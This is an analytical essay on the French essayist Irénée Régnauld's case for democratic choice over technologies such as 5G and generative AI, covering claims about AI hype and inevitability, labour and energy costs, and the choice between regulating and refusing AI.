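# Irénée Régnauld's critique of AI hype and generative AI

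## Irénée Régnauld's case for democratic choice over technology

Irénée Régnauld is a French essayist and sociologist who writes about the politics of digital technology. He has run the blog *Mais où va le web ?* (roughly, "Where is the web heading?") since 2014, and in 2017 he co-founded Le Mouton Numérique ("The Digital Sheep"), an association that draws attention to the social, political and environmental stakes of digital technology. According to La Fabrique's page for his latest book, *La sommation technologique*, he is a doctoral student at the EHESS, a graduate school of social sciences in Paris, and at INSA Rennes, an engineering school. The journalist Guillaud (2026) notes in *Dépasser les binarismes de la tech* that Régnauld now studies how software developers relate to AI.

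In *Technologies partout, démocratie nulle part* ("Technologies everywhere, democracy nowhere", 2020), Régnauld and Yaël Benayoun argue that technological choices should be everyone's business. Régnauld then wrote *Une histoire de la conquête spatiale* (2024), a history of space exploration, with Arnaud Saint-Martin, a sociologist of science and left-wing member of parliament. Lefèvre (2026), in *La technologie n'est pas intrinsèquement fasciste*, notes that Régnauld and Saint-Martin already called for more democratic control of technological choices in that book, and that the same idea is central to *La sommation technologique* ("The technological summons", September 2026). Régnauld's posts on the promises of AI companies and his views on regulating or refusing AI are part of this long-running argument. In the new book, he calls AI the latest episode in the long history of computerisation.

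Generative AI systems, such as ChatGPT, produce text, images, code or other content on request. They learn statistical patterns from very large collections of existing material and use those patterns to build new output.

Techno-criticism (*technocritique*) is a French current of thought that treats technologies as political choices, open to dispute and refusal. The historian François Jarrige, in a history of the current reviewed by La Vie des idées (2016), found very different authors and groups behind it. He concluded that no innovation is inevitable, since every period tests its innovations in conflicts whose outcome is uncertain. Régnauld (2026) devotes a chapter of *La sommation technologique* to criticising his own camp. He objects to thinkers whose implicit goal is a break with industrial modernity, and to those who answer AI only with a halt or a moratorium while leaving alone the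 capitalist order that funds it. The historians Allier and Lapière-Bourrély (2026) have since replied to him in *Qu'est-ce que la technocritique ?* by returning to the basics of the current and to the material side of technologies.

### The argument

Régnauld's interviews and the reviews of the 2020 book support a reconstruction in three premises and a conclusion:

1. A technology, once in place, settles questions about how people live together.
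2. Companies and governments usually make that choice before any public debate.
3. Where a choice shapes everyone's life, the people it affects have a right to make it.

So the people affected should decide whether to deploy a technology, and refusal has to be among the answers open to them.

Régnauld made the claim about social questions most fully in a 2020 interview with the magazine Alternatives Économiques. He said that people with different political visions struggle over what a technology will be and where it will go, and that technologies do not arrive by themselves under some law of evolution. Once a technology is in place, he argued, it confirms and extends the outlook of those who promoted it. The philosopher Adeline Barbin makes a similar case in *La démocratie des techniques* (2024). *To your machines, citizens!*, Deprez's review of Barbin's book, reports examples including the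 home washing machine, which suits the needs of a nuclear family, and genetically modified seed, which is sterile by design, so that farmers have to buy it again every year. Both arrangements organise how people live and work, though nobody voted on them.

Régnauld complained that the state chooses technologies before society has decided what it wants them for. Officials justify a new network with forecasts of rising data use, which he suspects are self-fulfilling. The premise that this usually happens is harder to support, because it generalises from particular cases. Régnauld named two areas in which societies have set limits, human cloning and anti-personnel mines. States had used mines for decades before many of them agreed on a ban, so even a late refusal is possible. His position depends on such exceptions, because there would be little point in asking citizens to decide if deployment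 always came before politics.

The moral case depends mainly on the premise about rights, which Régnauld largely takes for granted in the interview. Barbin argues for it directly, reasoning that technology affects everyone and is therefore a matter for democracy, which for Barbin includes the power to decide together what type of society to build. An elected government could accept all of this and answer that it already holds that power on everyone's behalf. Régnauld and Benayoun respond by proposing another institution, a permanent assembly of citizens drawn by lot, with real powers.

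Such an assembly could decide how to deploy a technology or whether to deploy it at all. Deciding how to deploy it means setting its safeguards, pace or price, and takes the deployment as given. An example from the 2020 book shows how easily debate about safeguards can crowd out the question of whether to deploy. Some advertising screens capture personal data from people who walk past. The debate over whether this was ethical and lawful let everyone avoid asking whether screens that consume energy and grab the attention of passers-by were a good idea at all.

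Consulting citizens after the decision gives them less than either power. Barbin distinguishes two official ways of dealing with the public. In the "deficit model", experts supply facts to people who supposedly lack them. In the "consultation model", officials also gather opinions, but they do so to make an innovation acceptable. European rules on labelling genetically modified food show the limit of both models, because shoppers can avoid the product but have no say on whether growing it was wise.

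### The 5G case

Régnauld's interview about 5G, the fifth generation of mobile phone networks, appeared on 22 September 2020. By then little remained to be decided. By its own account, the French telecoms regulator, Arcep, had begun allocating the main band of frequencies in December 2019 and had accepted four operators in March 2020. Arcep's *Modalités et conditions d'attribution des fréquences dans la « bande cœur »* (2020) sets the auction for 29 September, a week after the interview, to determine how much of the band each operator would get. Arcep issued the licences on 12 November, and the operators could use the frequencies six days later.

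Opposition to 5G had grown in the meantime. The Citizens' Climate Convention, a panel drawn by lot and convened by President Emmanuel Macron, asked the government to postpone 5G until after a full assessment of its environmental impact, according to Modern Ghana's *France's Macron promises to deploy divisive 5G technology*. Delépine (2020) reported that newly elected mayors in cities including Bordeaux and Nantes had promised voters a moratorium, and that activists had set fire to relay masts. On 13 September, nearly 70 left-wing elected officials and environmentalists also called for a moratorium. The next day, Macron told technology entrepreneurs that his opponents preferred "the Amish model" and "going back to the oil lamp", as quoted in an AFP report, Global Times' *French President Macron defends 5G technology over 'Amish' living* (2020).

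The remark treated a request for delay and evidence as a rejection of technology itself. It was also unfair to the Amish. Wesner writes in *The Amish, Macron & 5G* that they consider what a new technology will do to the family and the community before they adopt it, which is much like what the Convention had asked of the state. Régnauld's own objection was that contempt hardens opposition and feeds distrust, and he expected the remark to bring the president only more burnt masts.

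There were grounds for concern about 5G's energy use. In the National Assembly, Autain quoted the president of Bouygues Telecom, one of the four operators, as telling the Senate that every operator's energy use would rise markedly after the first year (*Déploiement de la 5G*). Régnauld wanted the debate to start from France's target of dividing its carbon dioxide emissions by six by 2050, and to ask whether and how 5G would help meet it. The forbidden question, he said, was what would happen if France did without 5G. He also rejected the usual arguments for closing the discussion, such as that France is "behind" its competitors or that 5G will bring factories home. He said that bringing industry back is a political choice, and that making it depend on a mobile network is technological determinism.

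In this one case, the dates support the claim that the choice came before the debate. The Convention makes the government's position more awkward, because Macron had said he accepted all but three of its proposals, and 5G was not among the three. Democratic bodies still had a part in the matter, since an elected government went ahead with the auction and opposition deputies challenged it. In a written question to the prime minister, Ruffin (2020) protested that the auction was going forward against the Convention's advice, and asked whether he meant to respect democracy and the Convention at all. Régnauld objected that the state imposed the choice from above, without consulting local elected officials or citizens.

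Régnauld's opposition to a referendum on 5G fits less well with the rest of the interview, since a referendum is the most direct way of letting people decide whether to deploy something. He argued that it would force a yes-or-no answer to a complex subject when there were several ways to deploy the network and still time to discuss them. But the auction was seven days away, which left hardly any time. His position is therefore that citizens should deliberate on both whether and how to deploy a technology, while refusal is still possible.

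### Bortzmeyer's review

Stéphane Bortzmeyer, a French network engineer, is a useful critic of the 2020 book because he shares its starting point. Seven months before reviewing it, he wrote in *À propos du débat sur la 5G* (Bortzmeyer, 2020) that no physical or social law made 5G inevitable, and asked who decided to deploy it and in whose interest. His review, *Technologies partout, démocratie nulle part* (Bortzmeyer, 2020), divides the book into an attack on pro-progress propaganda, a critique of the usual remedies and a search for better ones.

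He agrees most with the authors' attack on propaganda. He considers it anti-political as well as anti-democratic to say that a deployment is not up for discussion. It is also inconsistent, since the people who say that nobody can stop progress often add that France must catch up, which suggests that progress can stop. He shares the authors' suspicion of "ethical tech" and regards much ethical debate as a smokescreen, but he thinks they were distracted by it themselves when they spent so long on the self-driving car that must choose whom to kill.

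Bortzmeyer complains that the book groups unlike movements together as "anti-tech". Amazon warehouse workers are protesting against exploitation, Uber drivers want recognition as employees, and neither group has much in common with the opponents of Linky, France's smart electricity meter. This matters for anyone who counts protests as evidence that people reject technology, but the case for democratic choice does not depend on the count. He also regrets that the book accepts from both camps the idea that 5G is a major issue for society, and that it does not seriously examine the arguments about 5G, apart from the health scare, which it rightly dismisses. In a separate piece, he observes that choosing which subject becomes a controversy is already a political act. That is a problem for any citizens' assembly, because whoever sets its agenda holds part of its power.

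Bortzmeyer's more serious charge is that the authors sometimes treat technology as an autonomous being that will have this or that consequence. Cars did not spread on their own, he writes; people decided to dismantle railway lines in their favour. The charge does not fit Régnauld's considered view, since he made much the same point in the 5G interview. In the 2026 book, according to Guillaud, Régnauld also attributes the authoritarian drift to the French state and its policing rather than to anything intrinsic to digital technology. But the objection weakens the premise that deployment settles social questions. If a technology's effects depend on what people later do with it, deployment closes some options and leaves others open, and how many it closes varies by technology.

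Régnauld and Benayoun want citizens to judge in advance whether a technology will favour authoritarian tendencies or democracy. Bortzmeyer raises the hardest objection, that a technology's consequences often surprise even its inventors and change over time. People debating the internet before it spread would probably not have foreseen its effects, and nothing in the internet of the 1980s foreshadowed today's Facebook. The same objection applies to promoters' forecasts, so it is no reason to leave the decision to them. But it does mean that a single decision before deployment is worth less than Régnauld and Benayoun hope, and that citizens would need the power to revisit it. The 2026 book partly addresses this with a right to "de-digitise" certain activities.

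### Are citizens competent to decide?

Bortzmeyer's last objection is that the book includes no requirement that people learn something about a technical subject before they discuss it or decide on it. He says plainly that citizens must decide, and he has no patience with people who call them too stupid to choose. But he found the 5G debate full of nonsense on both sides, and he thinks professional politicians are no better informed than the public.

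Barbin answers the usual form of this objection, that technology should be left to experts because the public is incompetent, by separating the purposes of research from its results. Citizens would help decide, as early as possible, which goals scientists should pursue, which topics they should take up and which methods they may use, but they would not vote on what is true. Barbin argues that it is unclear why a small minority of scientists should set priorities that concern the whole of society. Barbin adds that politics already steers research, as anyone who has applied for funding knows, so the open question is how democratic the steering should be.

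This argument works well against rule by experts, since expertise in radio engineering gives nobody special authority on how much energy a country should use for faster downloads. It works less well against Bortzmeyer, who never asked for rule by experts. To decide about the energy, citizens need to know roughly how much 5G uses, which is a technical question, and Bortzmeyer admitted that he did not have the figures himself. There is also some tension in Barbin's position, which faults the deficit and consultation models for resting on a division between facts and values. The assurance that citizens will leave scientific results alone seems to need a similar division.

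Bortzmeyer says that citizens' conferences, which the 2020 book recommends, come closer to meeting his demand, because their members can learn about the subject before they give an opinion. The book ends its proposals with five accounts of real experiments in which citizens deliberated on technical matters, and he found these interesting. But only the members learn. Everyone else affected has to trust a small sample, and they get no direct vote, since Régnauld has doubts about a referendum.

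The Climate Convention's members had studied their subject, but the auction went ahead despite their request for a delay and an assessment. For a similar reason, Deprez, who finds Barbin persuasive, doubts that politicians, scientists or technology companies would listen to what citizens decide. In 2020, Régnauld proposed giving the assembly real powers. By 2026, he was looking more widely, to trade unions, public services and local authorities, a right not to digitise, and democratically controlled social ownership of the infrastructure that he believes a society cannot abandon to the market or to an authoritarian apparatus.

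## AI hype and the claim that adoption is inevitable

Régnauld calls for a democratic choice about AI, which makes sense only if societies can still refuse it. Technological inevitability is the claim that a technology will spread whatever a society decides, so people can only adapt. AI hype, meaning promotional claims that go beyond the evidence, often leads to the same conclusion, because if machines are about to overtake people, there seems to be no time to discuss whether to use them.

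Laurent Alexandre, a French doctor and essayist, argued this way in a November 2026 interview, *Les politiques sont perdus face à l'IA*. He predicted that AI would exceed the intelligence of almost all humans in 2027 and said that society could no longer put off adapting. Yet he also wanted to stop AI from improving itself without supervision or making decisions without human authorisation. Believing that such limits could hold means accepting that people have some say over AI.

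### Régnauld's posts on AI promises

Régnauld has written about AI hype on his blog since the first wave of enthusiasm for ChatGPT. On 5 December 2023, he described a mass of information, promises and stories about AI, including critical stories as well as cheerful ones. On 24 April 2024, he observed that people now commonly spoke of generative AI as technical progress. Both remarks are about how people talk about AI, and neither implies that the technology doesn't work.

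Régnauld's tone was more mocking in June 2025. On 11 June, he wrote that announcing artificial general intelligence (AGI) for tomorrow had become a habit, then corrected "tomorrow" to "in six months", the timeframe one chief executive had given. AGI is a hypothetical AI able to match people across all or nearly all intellectual tasks. On 20 June, he wrote that one innovation replaces another, and that promises of social emancipation through blockchain, a shared record that many computers keep without a central authority, had barely faded when the next promise arrived.

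Blockchain's record supports Régnauld on at least one product, digital identity systems. SKEMA Publika, a French business school's think tank, looked at research on these systems and found that a fashionable phase had produced a lot of talk but few lasting results. The supposedly decentralised systems still relied on some central authorities and struggled to meet legal standards of accountability and data protection. This is a good reason to ask for evidence when people make promises about the next technology, but we can infer very little from it about AI, which is a different technology and could succeed where blockchain did not.

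On 26 June 2025, Régnauld recommended an "original" paper on where such promises come from. *The role of history in shaping technological futures* (Arena, Fabre and Labardin, 2024) analyses consultancy firms' reports from 2015 to 2022 and shows how the firms projected technological promises into healthcare. It treats consultancies as "promissory organisations", which help to shape the future of markets through the promises they make. Firms that sell advice on digital change have an obvious interest in forecasting a lot of it. Almost all the reports predate ChatGPT, so the paper is evidence about how technological promises work in general, not about whether the promises of generative AI are false.

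### Three claims that critics run together

Criticism of AI hype often mixes three claims:

1. AI cannot do what its promoters promise.
2. What AI can do is not social progress.
3. The spread of AI is not inevitable.

The claims that AI works, that it benefits people and that its adoption is inevitable each need separate evidence. An AI system could do everything its makers promised and still leave most people worse off, and a useless one could spread because a ministry had bought it.

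Régnauld is clearest about inevitability, which he rejected in his 2020 interview on 5G. He touches on social progress in his post of 20 June 2025, which describes a faded promise of emancipation. Le Mouton Numérique, the association he co-founded, explicitly calls the supposed link between technical and social progress an ideological veil in an interview in *Décoder l'IA, reprendre le contrôle* (2026), a journal issue from the Belgian economic research group Gresea. The association also stresses that its members hold very different opinions, so its statements may not reflect his own views.

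His posts commit him to much less about AI's capabilities. In his post of 11 June 2025, he makes fun of forecasts that keep promising AGI soon, but someone can find those forecasts silly and still expect AI to become very powerful.

### What AI can do

People have made premature forecasts of human-level machines since the field of AI began. Tronçon (2024), in slides for a French AI conference, quotes two pioneers whose forecasts were wrong by decades, under the heading "media noise or manipulation". In 1965, Herbert Simon predicted that in less than 20 years machines would be able to do any task a person could do. In 1970, Marvin Minsky predicted a machine with the general intelligence of an average human within three to eight years.

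Mustafa Suleyman, co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, made a similar forecast more recently. According to Marketplace's *It's imperative* (2023), he said a machine able to replicate human intelligence could arrive within three years, a period that ended in September 2026.

Sceptics of AI's abilities have a poor record too. In July 2025, experimental systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best secondary-school students, enough for a gold-medal score. Alexandre pointed out in *Les politiques sont perdus face à l'IA* that by November 2026, researchers who had said AI would never solve high-level problems were finding that it could outdo them. AI also progressed beyond mathematics. Maxime Fournes of Pause AI, a group that campaigns to halt AGI development, said in Gresea in early 2026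 that AI could complete two-hour tasks on its own, up from 30 minutes a year before.

Most of the doubts about performance no longer hold after these results. Anyone who argued that generative AI could only rearrange its training material, and so would never solve hard new problems, was wrong. The joke about AGI in six months is also less convincing now. The chief executive's date was wrong, but the Olympiad results came only a month after the post, and AI has kept improving since. Missed dates are a weak argument against the next forecast, because a forecaster who gets the date wrong can still be right about the direction.

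These results do not settle whether AGI has arrived, because AGI requires breadth. Mathematics also suits AI unusually well because a computer can check proofs, which lets a system make thousands of attempts and keep the ones that work. Nobody can check a school reform or a diagnosis of loneliness that way. But these reservations are much smaller than those sceptics raised in 2023, and a critique of AI that still depended on the machines being incompetent would be hard to defend.

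### Whether it amounts to progress

Social progress is hard to measure, but businesses do measure their profits. The consultancy McKinsey reported in *The state of AI in 2025* (November 2025) that 39% of the people it surveyed saw any effect of AI on their company's operating profit. McKinsey is in the same industry as the firms that Arena and colleagues studied and has reason to want a higher number, so its low figure is easier to believe than a high one would be.

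The 39% figure does not show how large the gains were, and companies may have gained more since. Competition may also lead companies to pass the benefit on to customers in lower prices, which would leave profits unchanged. Profit is a poor measure of social progress, since a company can raise its profits by pushing costs onto other people. The survey is evidence against promoters' claims that companies could expect quick returns. It is much weaker evidence that AI is not social progress, because that depends on who benefits and who is harmed.

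In the interview with Gresea, members of Le Mouton Numérique say that the central question is whether anyone needs AI, given the mines and data centres it requires, rather than whether people use it. They also ask why critics should have to propose an alternative. This is a fair challenge to anyone who treats popularity as proof of value, but need is hard to judge. Few people needed a telephone before their neighbours had one. The association also points out that many technologies are useful, and sometimes vital, because societies are unequal, for instance when a device makes up for a building or service that disabled people cannot otherwise use. Deciding whose needs count is a political matter, and Régnauld wants it treated as one.

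### Suleyman's containment argument

On 7 November 2023, Régnauld opened a post with Suleyman's statement that AI must be "contained". The statement comes from *The Coming Wave* (2023), Suleyman and Bhaskar's book about AI and synthetic biology. Suleyman now runs Microsoft AI, so he also sells the technology he is warning about.

Suleyman begins his argument with inventors who could not control the consequences of their work. In a passage from the book that Rowe (2025) reprints in *FROM THE PAGE*, he writes that the computing pioneers Alan Turing and Gordon Moore could never have predicted social media or cyberattacks, let alone prevented them. He adds that Henry Ford could not prevent car crashes and that the designers of the atomic bomb could not prevent its use in a war. He thinks AI makes the problem worse because it advances quickly and soon becomes widely accessible, so more and more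 people can use it for purposes its makers never intended.

The first chapter of Suleyman's book is titled "Containment Is Not Possible", according to the blog post *Notes about The Coming Wave by Mustafa Suleyman*, but he told Marketplace that containment was imperative as well as nearly impossible. He thinks technology spreads by default and takes extraordinary effort to stop. In *AI's Wave*, Mitcham and Fuchs found the book informative and bold but "ultimately unsatisfying".

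The examples about inventors show only that inventors can lose control of a technology. Other people can still control a good deal of it. Ford could not prevent accidents, but governments brought in driving licences, speed limits and seat-belt laws. The designers of the atomic bomb lost control of it to states, and only nine states have nuclear weapons 80 years later. However, cars did spread almost everywhere, and the rules governed only how people drove them. Software is also far cheaper to copy than a bomb. Suleyman's argument is strongest for systems that a company has already released for anyone to download, because nobody can recall every copy. That makes the decision to release a system, which people still control, more important.

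### The reply to inevitability

Régnauld had already rejected this kind of reasoning in 2020. Le Mouton Numérique gives a fuller reply in Gresea, partly aimed at other techno-critics. The French thinker Jacques Ellul, Martin Heidegger and others held that technology is autonomous and generates itself. If so, it is inevitable and no democracy can control it. Pessimists of this school therefore agree with enthusiasts like Alexandre that technology is inevitable, and disagree only about whether this is good.

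The association answers that technologies spread through standards, public contracts, industrial decisions and class interests, all of which researchers can study. It accepts that technology determines some things, but argues that how much it determines depends on the period of negotiation in which people make a technical choice and sometimes lock it in. Techno-critics rarely have the upper hand in those negotiations, but a change of course or a reversal is not hard to imagine. Smartphones are an example of this locking in. When an administration makes a public service available only through a smartphone, people can hardly refuse to own one.

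The association also objects to speaking of "AI" as a single thing, since a spam filter and a large language model have little in common. Spam filters are probably here to stay, but that does not make a chatbot in every classroom inevitable.

What chatbots can do doesn't make their adoption inevitable. Capability determines what would happen if people used a system, but for the system to spread, somebody also has to pay for it, permit it, trust it and have a use for it. Régnauld opened a post on 30 September 2025 with an old slogan of the anti-nuclear movement, "Nuclear power? No thanks!" Germany closed its last three working reactors in April 2023. Whether or not that was wise, it shows that a rich country can give up a powerful technology it knows how to run.

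The evidence on adoption partly supports both sides. Oudeyer (2024), in *IA générative, société et éducation*, calls generative AI perhaps the fastest-adopted technology in human history and reports that more than 80% of secondary-school pupils already use it, for schoolwork or other purposes. No education ministry decided on this, and it is close to what Suleyman would predict. Industrial firms have been more cautious. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Résister à l'IA dans l'industrie* (2026) found selective, pragmatic resistance in France and the rest of Europe, rather than outright rejection.

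More than three years after ChatGPT appeared, industrial firms were still choosing where to use AI and where to do without it. That counts against the idea that every organisation must adopt it at once or perish. It does not rule out that adoption will happen more slowly but still inevitably, because a believer can always say that the rest will follow. But only a permanent halt in adoption could count against this reply.

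### The argument from competition

Competition supports the claim of inevitability better than any law of technological evolution does. Suppose two countries can each continue developing AI or pause. Continuing keeps a country from falling behind if its rival also continues, and gives it the lead if its rival pauses. Both therefore continue, even if they would both prefer a mutual pause. The same reasoning applies to companies.

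In Gresea, Fournes describes this trap, in which whoever regulates without international coordination is at a disadvantage. Companies seem to feel it too. *La dernière invention ?*, a newsletter from the French AI safety centre CeSIA, observed in June 2026 that the two most advanced AI companies were saying, in substance, that they might have to stop their work, even as they continued it. A sincere company caught in a race would behave this way, though a cynic would call it marketing.

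This is a serious problem for Régnauld's position, because a citizens' assembly in France could not stop a race between American and Chinese laboratories. But the argument holds only as long as the competitors have no enforceable agreement. Fournes thinks that a deal between the United States and China would be enough for a worldwide moratorium on AGI, and that China has an interest in one because it is behind. By the same logic, the United States has less reason to sign. Fournes also argues that humanity would probably not survive a superintelligence that did not share its aims, and this might do more to persuade Americans. A government that believed it would see nothing to gain from winning the race, or from continuing when its rival paused.

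The race is also mainly to build the most powerful systems, and it puts much less pressure on a hospital or a town hall to use them. Private companies face more pressure, since a firm that refuses a profitable tool can lose business to one that adopts it. But if most companies see no effect on their profits, as McKinsey found, firms that wait cannot yet be losing much. Countries that lead in building AI do not always lead in using it. Gresea's editors cite a Microsoft report from January 2026 that put Europe ahead of both the United States and China in the use of generative AI, although the leading developers are American and Chinese. Europeans evidently do not need to win the race to use AI, and they are not obliged to use it if they lose.

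## The costs of AI and who should decide on its use

Régnauld's most concrete reason for a society to turn AI down comes from the workplace. A post from 12 April 2024 opens with a quotation about how hard it is to chat with "the machine" over a coffee in the hope of changing one's schedule. The worker in this complaint still has a job but no longer has anyone to negotiate hours with.

### Scheduling by machine

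EU-OSHA, the EU's workplace safety and health agency, classes such software as AI-based worker management. These systems use data on the workplace, the staff and their tasks to make or suggest decisions about shifts, workloads, monitoring and appraisal.

Suppose a supermarket installs scheduling software that forecasts how many customers will come each hour, works out how many cashiers are needed, and fills the shifts at the lowest wage cost. A cashier who needed Wednesday afternoons free used to ask the supervisor, who might remember that she had covered for a colleague at Christmas. Now the roster reaches the supervisor at the same time as everyone else. The supervisor may still be able to change it, but head office will see the extra cost.

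When supervisors set the schedule, a cashier they disliked could end up working every Saturday. Software that applies one rule to everybody might be fairer, and EU-OSHA considers that AI-based management can benefit both workers and employers under certain conditions. But whoever buys and configures the software chooses that rule, including how to weigh predictable hours against savings on wages, and cashiers won't meet that person at work.

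Cashiers acting together have a better chance. They could negotiate minimum notice for changes, a right to swap shifts among themselves, and a named manager with authority to override the software. They could also ask whether the shop needs the system at all.

French law requires employers with at least 50 staff to consult the elected works council before introducing new technology. In February 2025, a court in Nanterre suspended a company's AI tools because the company had started using them before its council had given an opinion. But once the council has given its opinion, the employer can go ahead even if the council unanimously objects. In *L'IA au travail* (2024), a guide to workers' rights, the CGT union confederation complains that AI is sometimes introduced in companies and public offices without the staff or the public knowing.

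Companies in France were negotiating over AI before ChatGPT was released. *Négocier l'intelligence artificielle* (Greenan, Napolitano and Pillosio, 2024) maps these negotiations from 2017 onwards. The CESE, an official advisory assembly that includes unions, employers and associations, called for a new social dialogue in *Artificial intelligence, work and employment* (2025). Anact (2025), the national agency for working conditions, has reported on DIALIA, a union-led experiment to give such dialogue a larger role in governing AI. These examples make Régnauld's demand less unusual, although dialogue still falls short of a power to refuse.

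On 28 May 2025, Régnauld began another post by mentioning a research chair at the Fondation Mines Paris, the foundation of an engineering school. The chair studies the future of industry and work, and focuses on training, innovation and regions. Training and regions matter because a good agreement on rosters protects only the people still on the roster, not someone whose job disappears or a town that loses its main employer.

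### Jobs lost and jobs changed

SKEMA Publika's *IA et travail* (2026) notes that public debate usually concentrates on which jobs will disappear. The figures in that debate are often less reliable than they seem. A committee record of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of the French parliament, corrects press reports that a study had predicted the loss of five million jobs. The researchers had estimated the share of tasks that machines could potentially do, without allowing for changes in demand. If software takes over a third of a translator's tasks, an agency might employ fewer translators, or it might lower its prices and win more work. The same caution applies to a 2023 OECD estimate, cited in the record, that 27% of French jobs are at high risk of automation.

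Studies of what has already happened are more useful. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), the economists Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 Danish workplaces in late 2023 and 2024, covering 11 occupations exposed to AI chatbots. They linked the answers to official records of pay and hours, then compared workers whose employers encouraged chatbots with those whose employers did not. Chatbot users saved about 3% of their working time on average. Humlum and Vestergaard found no significant effect on earnings or hours in any occupation, and could rule out average effects larger than 1%.

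That is strong evidence against the idea that chatbots had already transformed work by 2024. It is much weaker evidence about 2026, because the data end before companies could hand whole tasks to AI agents. Denmark also has strong unions and generous retraining, which may soften the effects. In the United States, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used payroll records to find a 13% relative fall in employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI. Other causes, such as a slump in technology hiring, may explain part of that. But if employers adjust by not recruiting, the people who lose out have no works council to represent them, because they don't have a workplace yet.

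The sociologist Juan Sebastián Carbonell's account is closer to Régnauld's example. According to La Vie des idées (2025), Carbonell argued in a 2022 book that technological upheavals keep reorganising work instead of abolishing it, and that they have produced a new proletariat in digital services and logistics. The American figures cast some doubt on the first claim, at least for young people. The second claim fits what occupational health specialists report. Santé & Travail's *Intelligence artificielle* (2025) acknowledges AI's reputation for relieving people of repetitive tasks, but finds that it can also make work more intense or poorer in content.

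The complaint about the schedule would hold even if AI never destroyed a job. Someone who fears losing their livelihood may find it a small complaint, though, and a right to negotiate shifts would not protect them from a hiring freeze.

### Electricity and water

Régnauld's environmental concerns extend beyond AI. On 21 March 2024, he wrote that repetition has its virtues where the climate is concerned, and six days later he welcomed a report on the climate effects of spaceflight as a rarity. *L'IA contre les droits humains, sociaux et environnementaux* (2025), the founding manifesto of Hiatus, a coalition of French civil society organisations, makes the environmental case against AI more directly. Its signatories object that AI needs ever more chips and data centres, and therefore more raw materials, water and energy. They conclude that AI is accelerating ecological disaster, but they give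 no figures.

The International Energy Agency estimated in 2025 that data centres worldwide used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or 1.5% of global consumption. AI accounted for only part of this, as the total includes data centres that store photographs and stream films. The agency projected that data centres would use about 945 terawatt-hours in 2030, slightly more than Japan uses today, with AI as the main cause of the growth.

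Forecasts of data centres' electricity use depend heavily on assumptions about chips, demand and investment. In a 2024 report, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, estimated that US data centres used 176 terawatt-hours in 2023, or 4.4% of the national total, and projected that they would use between 325 and 580 in 2028. Even the 2023 figure comes from a model of how many servers companies had installed and how hard they ran them, because few operators publish meter readings. The European Union now requires larger data centres to report their energy and water use, which should improve later estimates.

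Data centres directly use less water than many people suppose. The Berkeley researchers estimated that US data centres consumed about 66 billion litres for cooling in 2023, or roughly 200 litres per American, which is less than one person uses at home in a day. The power stations that supplied their electricity consumed about 12 times as much. But national averages can hide local problems, because a town in a dry region may have to share one aquifer with a very large data centre.

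These figures support the claim that AI is quickly adding to electricity demand, but a sector that uses 1.5% of the world's electricity cannot be called a major cause of the ecological crisis so far. The harm also depends on the grid. A data centre in France runs mostly on nuclear and renewable power, so it causes far less carbon dioxide than the same building in a region that burns coal, although it still uses low-carbon electricity that could have replaced oil or gas elsewhere. Starting from the national climate target, as Régnauld wanted for 5G, would work well here, and would also credit AI with any emissions it helped to avoid.

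### Regulating, limiting and refusing

People who agree about these costs can still disagree about whether to regulate, limit or refuse AI. Regulation allows AI under conditions such as testing or human oversight. Limits rule out some uses or cap total use. Refusal means doing without AI, whether in one school, one company or a whole country.

On 23 October 2023, Régnauld called the regulation of AI a major question and noted that it brings together various schools of thought, including the most techno-optimistic. An AI company can welcome regulation because rules reassure customers and burden smaller rivals, so a call for regulation is little evidence of what someone wants.

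Régnauld discussed the AI Act, the EU's regulation on AI, on 20 February 2024, ten weeks after negotiators reached a political agreement on it. The Act mostly regulates AI by sorting systems by risk and placing duties on the makers and users of high-risk ones, which include software for recruiting staff or monitoring their performance. It also limits AI by banning certain uses outright, including most systems that claim to read employees' emotions. Hiatus dismisses the Act as promoting a growing market while passing for effective regulation. This criticism is partly fair, because common rules make it easier to sell AI across Europe, but a law made only to promote a market would have no reason to ban products.

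For Régnauld's purposes, a more specific weakness of the Act is that it gives workers no right to refuse a high-risk system. An employer must inform the affected workers and their representatives before using one at work, but a supermarket could comply fully and still leave its cashiers with no say in the decision.

Pièces et main d'œuvre, a French anti-industrial group, rejects the whole endless discussion of how to frame AI or adapt to it, which it believes serves to impose AI as an accomplished fact. It also mocks the adjectives that are supposed to redeem AI, such as "green", "inclusive" and "ethical". Judging by his treatment of "ethical tech" in 2020, Régnauld has some sympathy with this suspicion, but in his latest book he disagrees with refusing AI outright. The CGT accepts AI as a tool that can bring progress if there is control over data, algorithms and the conditions of their production.

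When Régnauld spoke to the Catholic daily La Croix in November 2025, the headline opened with the claim that artificial intelligence is a political question. By then hardly anyone in French politics disagreed. A year earlier, in *ChatGPT, et après ?* (2024), parliament's technology assessment office, OPECST, had called AI an increasingly political phenomenon that requires "une maîtrise démocratique" (democratic control). Hiatus also demands "maîtrise démocratique", along with a drastic limitation of AI's uses. But parliament can exercise democratic control by passing a law that speeds up deployment. Hiatus would not accept that result, which raises the question of whether its members want a democratic decision or a particular outcome.

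Régnauld develops his view of who should decide on AI's use more fully than his view of what they should decide. He would involve bodies such as citizens' assemblies, unions and local authorities, which suit different decisions. A works council can judge a rostering system, and a town council can judge a data centre's demand for water, but neither can do much about a model that a Californian company trains and residents use on their phones.

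The government has also tried to involve the public. *IA : la voie citoyenne*, from the Conseil de l'IA et du numérique, describes a session linked to the Paris AI summit of February 2025. The organisers asked how citizens, employees and users of public services could influence decisions about AI, because they did not want it to develop without citizens' involvement. Régnauld would presumably also want citizens to be able to stop some AI development.

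### "Nuclear power? No thanks!"

In September 2025, Régnauld recalled an anti-nuclear slogan from one of modern Europe's most successful campaigns to refuse a technology. He introduced it as something from a time gone by, echoing Charles Aznavour's song *La Bohème*, and described the red sun on its badge. Danish activists designed the badge in 1975, and ten years later Denmark's parliament removed nuclear power from the country's energy plans.

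Austria went further in November 1978, when 50.5% of voters rejected the start-up of a completed nuclear plant at Zwentendorf. The plant has never run. This counts against the claim that a technology cannot be stopped once the money has been spent. It is also slightly at odds with Régnauld's opposition to a yes-or-no vote on 5G, because such a vote stopped the plant, and he wants politics to be able to stop technologies. But the Austrians were voting on a single plant, and a yes-or-no question about AI would be far vaguer.

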